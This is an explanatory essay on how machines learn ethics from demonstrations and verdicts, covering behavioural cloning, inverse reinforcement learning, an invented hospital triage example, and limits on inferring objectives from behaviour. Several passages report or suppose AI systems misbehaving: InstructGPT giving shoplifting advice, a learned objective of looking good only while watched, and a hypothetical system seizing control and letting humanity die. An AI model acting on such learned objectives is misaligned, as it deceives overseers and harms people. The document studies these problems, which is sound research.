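# Hidden objectives in machines that learn ethics from examples

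## What examples teach and what they leave out

Machine ethics is the study of how to make autonomous systems behave ethically. A designer can write ethical rules into a system or train it on cases in which people acted or judged well. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, describe two systems from 2006 that learned from examples. MedEthEx, an adviser on medical dilemmas, was given a list of duties and a set of dilemmas with their decisions, and inferred which duties outrank others. Marcello Guarini gave a neural network no duties, only dilemmas labelled permissible or not. The network was very sensitive to the mix of examples. If one actor appeared more often than another, it could learn a different ethical rule for each.

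Experts can sometimes demonstrate a task more easily than they can program it or capture it in a formula, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Ethics seems well suited to teaching by example, since people who agree about a case often disagree about the principle behind it. But an example records what someone did, not why. If two different aims would have led to the same conduct in every recorded case, a system trained on those cases could learn either aim, and its designer may not know which.

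### The basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that maps each situation to an action. A thermostat has a very simple policy. It turns the heat on below 19 degrees and off otherwise.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation or action to express how good it is. Abel and colleagues imagine a robot that must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. They award 10 points for bringing the object out by the short route and 6 for the long one. They subtract 10 if the object burns. If the robot burns, they subtract 20 if its owner valued it above the object and 5 otherwise. These numbers encode an ethical position. Once someone has chosen them, the best policy is the one that collects the most points on average, and *reinforcement learning* searches for it by trial and error.

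A *demonstration* is a recorded example of the conduct or judgement the system should learn, such as a camera image from one moment of a drive paired with the driver's steering angle.

*Behavioural cloning* trains a system to output the action that the demonstrator took. To teach a system to drive, engineers log many pairs of image and steering angle, choose a network, and adjust it until its steering comes close to the driver's. Nobody states or infers an objective. CeSIA's *Learning from imitation*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes the aim as copying the behaviour regardless of the demonstrator's goals.

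*Inverse reinforcement learning* is less direct. It looks first for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, then for a policy that scores well on it. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy might contain "turn right at this intersection", which is no help at an intersection the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might instead recover a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which also applies to streets the expert never used. However, several reward functions can fit the same routes.

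MacGlashan and Littman, in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (2015), compared copying an expert's moves with inferring the reward behind them. They generated four expert routes across a 30-by-30 grid in which a blue cell was the goal and red, green and purple cells were obstacles that carried a penalty. They then set three problems that the routes did not cover: two new starting points and a new location for the blue cell. A decision tree trained to copy the expert's moves reached the goal from both new starts, hitting one obstacle from the first and four from the second, but failed when the goal moved. Inverse reinforcement learning with a long planning horizon solved all three problems without hitting an obstacle, but took about thirty times as long to train (8.0 seconds against 0.27). The grid suited this method because the true reward depended only on cell colours, which were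 exactly the features the learner had to work with. Nobody has a comparable list of the features that determine whether conduct is ethical.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A language model fresh from general training continues whatever text it receives, so a question about returning a faulty kettle may produce more questions about kettles. Developers then teach it to answer by training it on examples of a human expert following written instructions, which is close to behavioural cloning. They often add a stage in which people, or another AI, judge the model's answers. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the reward model as a proxy for human preferences. It adds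 that each stage of training has its own objective, so the finished model results from a blend of partly conflicting objectives.

### Whose values?

When people say a system "has learned our values", they could mean any of three things. The demonstrators have their own values, which shaped what they did. The designer has an *intended objective*, which they want the system to pursue. The trained system has a *learned objective*, which is what its choices actually aim at, so far as they aim at anything.

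The demonstrators' values and the intended objective can differ before training even starts. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, notes that the preferences people reveal through their conduct can be irrational, malicious or based on false information, and that people who live with poverty or discrimination may have lowered their hopes to avoid disappointment. If a designer wants a system to treat people fairly but trains it on such conduct, no learning algorithm will fix the mismatch. Looking for better demonstrators raises the question of who should teach the system, which Abel and colleagues list among their open problems, along with what to do when teachers conflict. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work combining the two fields, classed thirteen papers under "human expert values", and found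 that most papers do not explicitly state which ethics the researchers mean to implement.

The learned objective is hard to identify even in simple cases. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) uses the example of a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. Its goal could be this piece, any piece, or an end to hunger, and the run would look the same. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by counting as a goal any task that the system's behaviour can be viewed as solving, without claiming that the system represents the goal internally. On that definition, a system can have several goals at once in the same setting. Attributing a *motive* to the system is a stronger claim, because a motive is the internal cause that makes it choose one action over another.

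OpenAI fine-tuned the language model InstructGPT from human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues consider two explanations. The training questions may have been mostly innocent, so that "give an informative answer" fitted them as well as the intended objective did, and the model learned that instead. Or the raters, whom OpenAI had told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, would perhaps have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model learned what they taught it. If the first explanation is right, adding harmful questions to the training set might help. If the second is right, the same raters would have preferred harmful answers to those questions too. Shah and colleagues regard the matter as unsettled. Investigators therefore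 have to trace a failure to its source before they blame the objective, a point *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also makes.

The methods differ in which of these things anyone writes down:

| Method | Demonstrators' values | Intended objective | Learned objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function written by hand | Not used | Written, as the designer's attempt at it | Implicit |
| Behavioural cloning | Implicit in the recorded actions | Implicit in the choice of demonstrators | Implicit |
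| Inverse reinforcement learning | Written, as an estimate | Implicit in the choice of demonstrators | Implicit |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Implicit in the examples | Implicit in the choice of examples | Implicit |
| Fine-tuning with a reward model | Captured in part, as a network's scores | Written in part, in the instructions to raters | Implicit |

The last column is the same in every row. Even when a reward function is specified, training may produce a policy that optimizes for a different objective, as experiments on learned objectives have found.

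### An invented example: 200 triage decisions

The hospital in this example is invented, and so are all its numbers. It wants an assistant that decides which of two waiting patients a doctor should see first. It trains the assistant on 200 cases from its own emergency department, and in every one of them the staff put the sicker patient first. Consider two objectives that would lead to those choices:

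- Objective A: greatest need first.
- Objective B: avoid a recorded complaint.

Objective B fits because very sick patients who have to wait tend to complain, or have relatives at the desk who do. In all 200 cases, the sicker patient was also the one whose wait was more likely to lead to a complaint.

An observer who wants to weigh A against B can use Bayes' rule in its odds form:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{choices} \mid A)}{P(\text{choices} \mid B)}$$

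The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. To get the likelihood of a set of demonstrations under some reward function, MacGlashan and Littman multiply together the probabilities that someone pursuing that reward would choose each recorded action. They allow for slips, so even the best action has a probability below 1. Suppose that staff would pick the sicker patient with probability 0.95 in each of these 200 cases, whether they pursue A or B. The probability of the whole record is then 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 0.000035, under either objective, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

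The 200 cases therefore leave the odds unchanged. An observer who started at even odds is still at even odds, and one who started at 4 to 1 for A, because they thought medical staff usually care about need, is still at 4 to 1. The second observer's confidence comes entirely from what they believed beforehand. Another 2,000 cases of the same kind wouldn't change the odds either. This is called *underdetermination*, which means that the same examples fit two or more objectives equally well.

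In one more case, an unconscious patient with no relatives arrives at the same time as a man with a broken wrist, whose family is already annoyed. The staff take the unconscious patient first. Under A, the probability of that choice is 0.95. Under B it is 0.10, because the family may well complain and nobody will complain for the unconscious patient. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, so even odds become 9.5 to 1, or roughly a 90% probability for A. The observer who began at 4 to 1 in favor of A is now at 38 to 1, and a cynic who began at 1 to 4 is now at about 2.4 to 1 in favor of A.

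The result depends on the 0.10 figure. An observer who thinks that complaint-averse staff would also fear an inquest might put it at 0.6, which would give a ratio of only about 1.6 to 1. The calculation also compares only the objectives that somebody thought to include, and an omitted one, such as "avoid official trouble of any kind", might fit all 201 cases.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) distinguishes between goals that lead to different behaviour but happen to match in the record, as A and B did for 200 cases, and goals that lead to the same behaviour everywhere. A well-chosen case can tell the first kind apart, but no case can do so for the second.

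People who set out to teach seem to look for well-chosen cases. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people who simply performed a task with people who performed it in order to teach. In its grid task, several routes lead to the same goal, and the model of teaching predicts that a teacher will favour the route that is harder to mistake for a route to another goal. Participants changed their behaviour in line with the model. Hospital records, by contrast, come from triage staff who were doing their jobs rather than trying to teach a machine, so nobody looked for instructive cases such as the unconscious patient with no relatives.

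The learner can identify some of the gaps in its examples itself. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns from demonstrations how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The demonstrations leave unclear whether distance from the laptop is unimportant or they failed to show how to treat it. The proposed system names the features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that target them.

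### The observer and the trained network

The triage calculation describes an observer who revises the probabilities of several hypotheses about the staff. It does not imply that the assistant, after training on the same 201 cases, has a 90% chance of pursuing objective A. Behavioural cloning adjusts a network until its outputs match the recorded choices closely enough on average, and the new case is only half a percent of the data. A network could get that case wrong and still agree with the staff 99.5% of the time. It could also memorise the case as an exception, or learn "unconscious patients first", which is neither A nor B.

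According to Shah and colleagues, when several functions fit the examples well, the one a network learns depends on its inductive biases (the tendencies built into its design and training) and on chance, such as its random starting values. One such tendency is a preference for simple functions. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model it as a trade-off in which a learner gives up a simple shortcut for a more complex feature only when the better fit to the data outweighs the added complexity. If they are right, a single odd case may well be too little to make a network give up the shortcut. They tested the theory on a semi-synthetic benchmark, so applying it to moral judgements is a guess. It is also unclear whether A or B is simpler for a network. The answer could depend on whether the hospital's records have a field for next of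 kin.

Inverse reinforcement learning comes closer to the observer because it at least forms hypotheses about reward. But *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) notes that deep learning versions typically return a single estimate of the reward function. A hospital that used one might get back "greatest need first" without being told that "avoid a recorded complaint" fitted the examples just as well.

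Some researchers hold that good enough examples are sufficient to teach a machine ethics. Others hold that behaviour alone cannot identify an objective, or that training can produce an objective different from the intended one. Some want developers to write the norms down, and some want systems to learn the reasons along with the examples. They also disagree about whether moral tests reveal a system's motive, whether an audit can find it, and whether anyone must know it before trusting the system with serious decisions.

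## The view that good examples are enough

People learn much about right and wrong from other people before they can state any principle. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, argue that machines could learn the same way. They start from Aristotle's virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, rather than which rule applies or which outcome is best. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires, comes only with experience, so the young cannot have it. Berberich and Diepold conclude that a machine cannot have it either until it has learned from realistic cases.

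People who hold this view doubt that rules are enough, because right action depends on the details of each situation. A self-driving car that followed the law blindly might still be waiting at a red light after three hours. Rules also apply only once someone has noticed a moral question. A seated bus passenger, for example, has nothing to decide until an elderly woman gets on and finds every seat taken. The main difficulty is noticing her, because deciding what to do after that is fairly easy.

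Berberich and Diepold want machines to learn from moral exemplars, people whose conduct is unusually good. With inverse reinforcement learning, designers would not have to turn their moral intentions into a formula. Old accounts of saints and heroes are too few and too remote from modern life to train on, so Berberich and Diepold suggest collecting new examples from volunteers. They expect volunteers who know they are being recorded to behave better than usual. That might improve the examples, but the objective "look good while watched" would then fit them as well as "do what is right".

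Berberich and Diepold would call a machine moral, for all practical purposes, if nobody could distinguish its moral behaviour from a person's. On this view, a system needs no further objective if it acts as a decent person would. Critics dispute that right answers show moral competence. Berberich and Diepold concede that a machine trained on examples would struggle to give reasons for its actions, which is one motive for teaching it reasons as well.

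### Learning from ordinary conduct

Exemplars are scarce, but there are plenty of records of ordinary people. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) assumes that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal the person is pursuing. The designer of a shopping robot could then write a reward only for shopping, and the robot could learn ethical behaviour, such as helping a lost child, from records of people pursuing other goals.

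Their method adds a second reward to the one for the task:

$$R_{\text{total}}(s,a) = R_{\text{task}}(s,a) + H(s,a)$$

Here *s* is the situation and *a* the action. The method first estimates from the records how likely people are to take each action in each situation, then compares those probabilities with the robot's:

- If people almost never take an action and the robot is more likely than they are to take it, H is a penalty.
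- If people usually take an action and the robot is less likely than they are to take it, H is a bonus.
- Otherwise H is zero.

The size of the penalty or bonus depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty or bonus therefore shrinks as the robot's behavior becomes more like people's.

Wu and Lin tried this on three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room containing 16 babies, five of them crying, to fetch milk. The task reward gives 20 points for reaching the milk and takes away 1 for each step that doesn't reach it, regardless of what happens to the babies. With the added reward, the robot learned to walk over fewer quiet babies and to comfort more of the crying ones. It comforted more than the simulated humans did, because it could plan a whole route while they reacted only to babies next to them.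 In the second task, a car learned to hit fewer injured cats without a significant rise in collisions. In the third, it picked up more elderly people stranded in traffic, though its driving score fell slightly.

Wu and Lin generated the "human" data in all three tasks from simulated people who mostly followed ethical rules that Wu and Lin had written, such as stepping around quiet babies 95% of the time. The experiments show that a robot can learn a rule from such data while pursuing another goal, but they do not test whether real conduct contains the right rules. The method can also penalize conduct because it is rare. Suppose one passer-by in fifty stops to help a man slumped in a doorway, and the designer has set the threshold for "almost never" at 5%. A robot that learned to stop more often than the passers-by do would receive a penalty.

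Pooling many people's behaviour might cancel out their individual failings. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, model each teacher as pursuing a slightly distorted version of one shared reward function. They defend this with the philosopher John Rawls's comparison of morality to grammar, whose rules speakers know but sometimes break by mistake. They prove that if the distortions are small, a policy that matches the teachers' average behaviour does nearly as well as the best possible policy. However, adding teachers does not necessarily close the remaining gap. In one case they construct, the teachers split evenly among three actions although one is better, and an algorithm could not identify the better one even with unlimited data. In the worst case, no algorithm does better than copying a teacher picked at random.

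### Learning from verdicts

Other researchers have collected people's moral judgments instead of examples of their conduct. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, virtue, duty, utility and common-sense morality. The best fine-tuned model averaged about 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder one. In three of the five areas, a model got credit only if it labelled every case in a group of related cases correctly.

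Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained a system called Delphi on about 1.7 million judgements and put it online in October 2021. It agreed with the human verdict on about 92% of test cases. Visitors soon found that small changes of wording could reverse its answers. It sometimes approved of an appalling act when a visitor added that the act would make everyone happy.

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat and colleagues (2022) objected to the project itself as well as to its mistakes. A model trained on crowdworkers' verdicts predicts what those workers would say, and Talat and colleagues argued that presenting the prediction as an ethical judgement turns a description into a norm. The Delphi team's later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes a system that predicts the moral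 judgements of US participants. The paper acknowledges the system's limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases, and explores combining learned judgements with explicit principles.

These scores come from language models of 2020 and 2021, which far more capable models have since replaced, so they don't show the limit of what a system can learn from examples. But a higher score on the same labels would not answer Talat's objection, because the labels would still record what a particular group of people said.

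### How small errors grow

Delphi answered one question at a time, but a system that acts also affects which situations it encounters next. If a driving policy cloned from a careful driver steers slightly too far to the right, the car soon reaches the edge of the road. The driver never went there, so the policy has no example of how to get back. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system encounters in use. When one error leads to more errors in this way, researchers call it *compounding error*.

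Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose that a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in situations the demonstrator visits, that a task lasts T steps, and that a bad step costs at most 1. The expected loss is then at most about

$$T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the limit is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If the demonstrator corrects the learner during training and the learner can recover from its mistakes, the limit falls to Tε, or 0.1.

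*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally. The learner has T chances to make its first error, and if it is completely lost after that, the error could spoil up to T steps. In the example, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is about 9.5%, and the average loss is 4.9 steps. That is about half the limit of 10, but nearly 50 times what the loss would be if each error spoiled only one step.

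*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a widely used method for including the demonstrator's corrections. The learner acts, the demonstrator marks what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again with those corrections. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a 3D racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.* Mistakes in these games are harmless, but a hospital could not let an assistant neglect patients so that nurses could mark its mistakes, some of which would be irreversible.

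Cloning without corrections may do better than the classical limit suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it can avoid the quadratic penalty under certain conditions:

- The learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it heavily for giving a low probability to what the demonstrator actually did.
- The policies it can represent include the demonstrator's.
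- It uses the same parameters at every step, as neural networks usually do.
- The demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation.

The number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below a given level then grows in proportion to the length of the task, not its square. The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. The learner's run matches the demonstrator's until the learner first departs from what the demonstrator would do, so the chance of a departure is the same whether it is measured on the learner's runs or the demonstrator's. This avoids multiplying a per-step error by the number of steps. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the cloned policies' losses, scaled for task length, did not grow as the task got longer.

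The requirement of a consistent demonstrator is hard to meet in ethics. Two triage nurses may choose differently, and so may one nurse on two different shifts. Foster and colleagues prove that when the demonstrator's choices vary, the quadratic growth can return even if the demonstrator corrects the learner, though it is reduced if mistakes are recoverable. Continuous actions, such as steering angles, add another difficulty. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a case in which the lower limit on the gap between two runs grows exponentially, by at least a sixteenth with every step, while the gap is small.

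### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator designed for a world that cannot be restarted after a mistake. The imitator has no separate training phase. It weights hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy by how well each has predicted the demonstrator's choices so far. At every step, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading hypotheses gives to that action. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, it uses the remaining probability to hand the choice to the demonstrator.

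In the invented hospital, objective A (greatest need first) and objective B (avoid a recorded complaint) would both still be leading hypotheses when the unconscious patient arrives alongside the man with the broken wrist and the annoyed family:

| | Unconscious patient first | Broken wrist first |
|---|---|---|
| Objective A | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Objective B | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Lowest value | 0.10 | 0.05 |

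The lowest values add up to 0.15, so the imitator would ask the staff with probability 0.85. In the ordinary cases, A and B gave the same probabilities, so it would not need to ask.

Cohen and colleagues tested the design on a toy problem in which an imitator helps a travel agent choose restaurants for three fussy clients. Clients leave if their recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator consulted the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, and the imitator consulted the agent in about 4% of those steps.

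They also prove that the imitator asks less and less often. Their main guarantee limits the probability of a bad event with the imitator in charge. That limit approaches zero as the probability of the same event with the demonstrator in charge throughout approaches zero. The guarantee holds as long as the true policy stays among the leading hypotheses, which is very probable if the imitator is cautious enough about discarding them. It also requires that the world respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

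In practice these limits can be very loose. With the settings of the restaurant example and equal starting weights for its 531,441 hypotheses, the theorem on asking caps the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The imitator stayed far below that cap, but the theorem does not explain why. The guarantee also only compares the imitator with the demonstrator, so it offers no protection against harm that the demonstrator would probably have caused anyway.

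### How far a faithful copy can be trusted

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the case for imitation to the most extreme risk, human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human, and training is meant to eliminate such poor imitations.

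Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a part of the system pursuing its own goals. One exception is Krueger's suggestion that a learner might adopt "achieve this goal as well as possible" instead of "achieve this goal as a human would" because the first is a simpler idea. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to ensure success, and that a system capable of taking over the world should be able to tell the two apart.

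One weakness in their argument is that no human has been able to dominate everyone else, so the record contains no examples of what people do with that power, and some might well use it. Cohen and Hutter's discussion of fiction suggests a reply. A person writing a story about a superintelligence cannot produce a plan that would actually take over the world, so a system that imitates the writer should not produce one either. This seems right for a faithful imitator, because copying people is an unlikely way to gain powers that no person has. But the argument then depends on the system staying close to human ability.

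Developers train leading language models for reward as well as imitation, with a penalty for straying too far from the original predictive model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail. A good predictor is uncertain in an unfamiliar situation and gives some probability to many actions, including bad ones, and training for reward can exploit this. The safety argument for imitators therefore does not automatically apply to a system trained for reward. The paper proposes an alternative that builds on the imitator that asks for help.

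Avoiding extinction is also a low standard for ethics. A faithful copy of an ordinary person might favour a friend or lie to avoid embarrassment. To trust the copy with moral decisions, a designer needs good demonstrators. The designer must also assume that the situations the copy meets will resemble the examples, or that it will recognise when they do not.

Berberich and Diepold recognize the difficulty of relying on new situations to resemble the training examples. Morally extreme situations are rare, so a machine that learned only from everyday life would take a very long time to encounter enough of them. Creating them deliberately would be wrong, and a safe re-enactment would lack the danger that made them extreme. They conclude that realistic simulation may be the best option.

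Recognising an unfamiliar case is hard too. The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree, and its guarantees assume that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the hypotheses. They admit this is unrealistic in many settings. Suppose the hospital's imitator considered only policies that rank patients by pulse and blood pressure. A man who had just taken an overdose might have normal readings. Every hypothesis would then put him at the back of the queue, so the imitator would not ask for help.

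## The view that behaviour alone cannot identify an objective

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the objective behind people's behaviour, in the hope that it will still apply when circumstances change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that economists have long wanted the same thing. A reward function that reproduces what people do today may wrongly predict what they will do after the rules change.

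Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even if the observer has a complete and accurate record of it. Some differ in ways that never affect what a system does, but others would lead it to act very differently in a new situation.

### Inferring a reward function step by step

Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that behave successfully in a particular domain.

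In the basic version, the observer knows every state the demonstrator can be in, every available action, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The observer also knows the demonstrator's *discount factor*, written γ, which says how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. Finally, the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy and assumes that it is the best policy for some reward function. To test a candidate reward function, the observer can proceed as follows:

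1. Work out the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward that the demonstrator can expect from there by following the observed policy.
2. In each state, compare the observed action with every alternative. The observed action must lead, on average, to next states that are worth at least as much.
3. Keep the candidate if it passes in every state.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the test as a single condition, which must hold for every action *a*:

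$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

*R* lists the reward of each state. *P*π and *P*a give the probabilities of reaching each next state under the observed policy and under action *a*, respectively. *I* is the identity matrix. The part of the formula from the inverse onwards gives the values from step 1.

Suppose there are only two states, 0 and 1, and the demonstrator can move between them or stay put. She always goes to state 1 and stays there. The condition then reduces to R(1) ≥ R(0). Rewards of 0 and 1 satisfy it, as do 0 and 100, or −3 and −2. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it. When the reward is zero everywhere, no action is worse than any other, so that reward is consistent with any behaviour.

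Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. For each state, their method takes the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, then picks the reward function that maximises the sum of these gaps. Amin and Singh describe a version with an added penalty that favours reward functions that are zero in most states. A computer can solve this problem efficiently, and the method rules out the all-zero answer when a better-separated one exists. But it is a rule of thumb, because the demonstrations don't show whether the demonstrator's preferences were strong or mild.

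### Differences that do not matter

Some of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. Adding the same number to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh give the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They compare the choice to counting in dollars or cents.

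*Potential-based shaping* changes the rewards more thoroughly. It gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward for moving from *s* to the next state *s'* with

$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding a state's potential to the reward on entering it and subtracting that potential on leaving keeps the best policies the same in every environment. Over a long run, these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no choice can change.

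In the two-state example, let γ be 0.9, and let each step that begins in state 1 pay 1. Set Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 10:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Go from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay in state 1 | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| Go from 1 to 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |

With the original rewards, staying in state 1 forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, while leaving and coming straight back is worth 9.1. With the shaped rewards, the same choices are worth 0 and −0.9. Staying is better by 0.9 in both cases. As descriptions of a person, though, the first column would describe someone who likes being in state 1, while the second would describe someone who loves arriving and hates leaving but gets nothing from being there.

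Ng and Russell's version assumes that the demonstrator always takes the best action. Many later methods assume instead that she takes better actions more often, so the observer can learn from how often she takes each one. Cao and colleagues show that even then the observer lacks one number per state. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward function contains n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. In the two-state example, the observer must find four numbers but has information about only two. The missing numbers correspond to the values of the states. The observer can learn how much the demonstrator likes an action's immediate reward and later consequences combined, but not how much comes from each.

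Two papers from 2026 give the same answer more generally. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* concludes that expert behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a potential for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result beyond short lists of states and actions. In a fixed environment, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour only if they differ by shaping, by changes in situations the demonstrator never reaches, or both.

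### Differences that matter

The harm can come from situations that the demonstrator never reaches. If the example had a state 2 that nobody could reach while the demonstrations were being recorded, a reward of 0 in that state would fit the record perfectly, and so would a reward of 5.

Now someone opens a door from state 1 to state 2. If the reward in state 2 is 5 per step, moving there and staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46, against 10 for staying in state 1. If the reward is 0, the same move is worth only 1. A system that had inferred a reward of 5 would go through the door, and if the true reward were 0, it would get 1 instead of 10. A system that had inferred 0 would stay, and if the true reward were 5, it would get 10 instead of 46. More recordings from before the door opened could not have helped either system choose correctly.

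Amin and Singh show that the same ambiguity can arise in places the demonstrator does visit. In a small maze, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square marked *x*. The agent may value only *x*, or it may also value a second square, *y*, but less than *x*, so that it passes through *y* only if *y* lies on a shortest route. Both explanations fit, but a maze with different walls can distinguish them. There, an agent that values *y* goes to it when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4.

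Shaping can also become harmful if the learner records the rewards in the wrong form. Suppose the demonstrator moves from state 0 to state 1 by pressing the left-hand button, while the right-hand button does nothing. The learner might attach the shaped reward of 9 to pressing the left-hand button instead of to moving from state 0 to state 1. If someone then swaps the wires so that the right-hand button leads to state 1, the learner would keep pressing the left-hand button for a reward of 9 a step and never reach state 1.

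### A person's wants and how she acts on them

The demonstrators considered so far choose well, apart from random slips. Real people also make systematic mistakes, such as putting off work that they want to finish. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about someone's preferences without knowing how rational that person is.

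Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her good sense, bad habits and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy and must infer both parts. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit the observed policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces that policy no matter what reward function it receives.

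Consider a triage nurse who always takes the sickest patient first:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| R: the sickest should go first | Rational: does what best achieves the reward |
| −R: the sickest should go last | Anti-rational: does what worst achieves the reward |
| Zero: the order does not matter | Indifferent: follows a fixed habit |

All three rows predict the same choice for every possible pair of patients. Even the case of the unconscious patient with no relatives, which helped to distinguish concern for need from fear of complaints, cannot distinguish between the rows. But a system that accepted the second row and tried to give the nurse what she wants would treat the sickest patients last.

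Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage as *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best that any policy could achieve under the true reward function. They use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever the system does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. The observer can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour.

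A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Scientists often choose between theories this way, and an anti-rational nurse seems needlessly complicated. To test the idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. Their argument has four steps:

- Any pair that fits already contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. The program for the pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the program for the policy alone.
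- The indifferent pair needs only the program for the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is about as short as a fitting pair can be.
- The anti-rational pair is the true pair with two minus signs added. Its program is nearly the same length, so simplicity hardly distinguishes R from −R.
- The true pair is probably longer than the indifferent one, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

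The first three steps follow from the mathematics for any reasonable programming language, though someone could rig a language to make the true pair short. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently and that people disagree about what counts as rational. A description of someone's true wants and biases would then contain information that her behaviour does not.

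The designer of a hospital system is unlikely to adopt the theory that nurses want the sickest patients to wait, and can exclude it by assuming that people usually get some of what they aim for. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a plausible want a *normative assumption*, and observation alone cannot establish it. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree.

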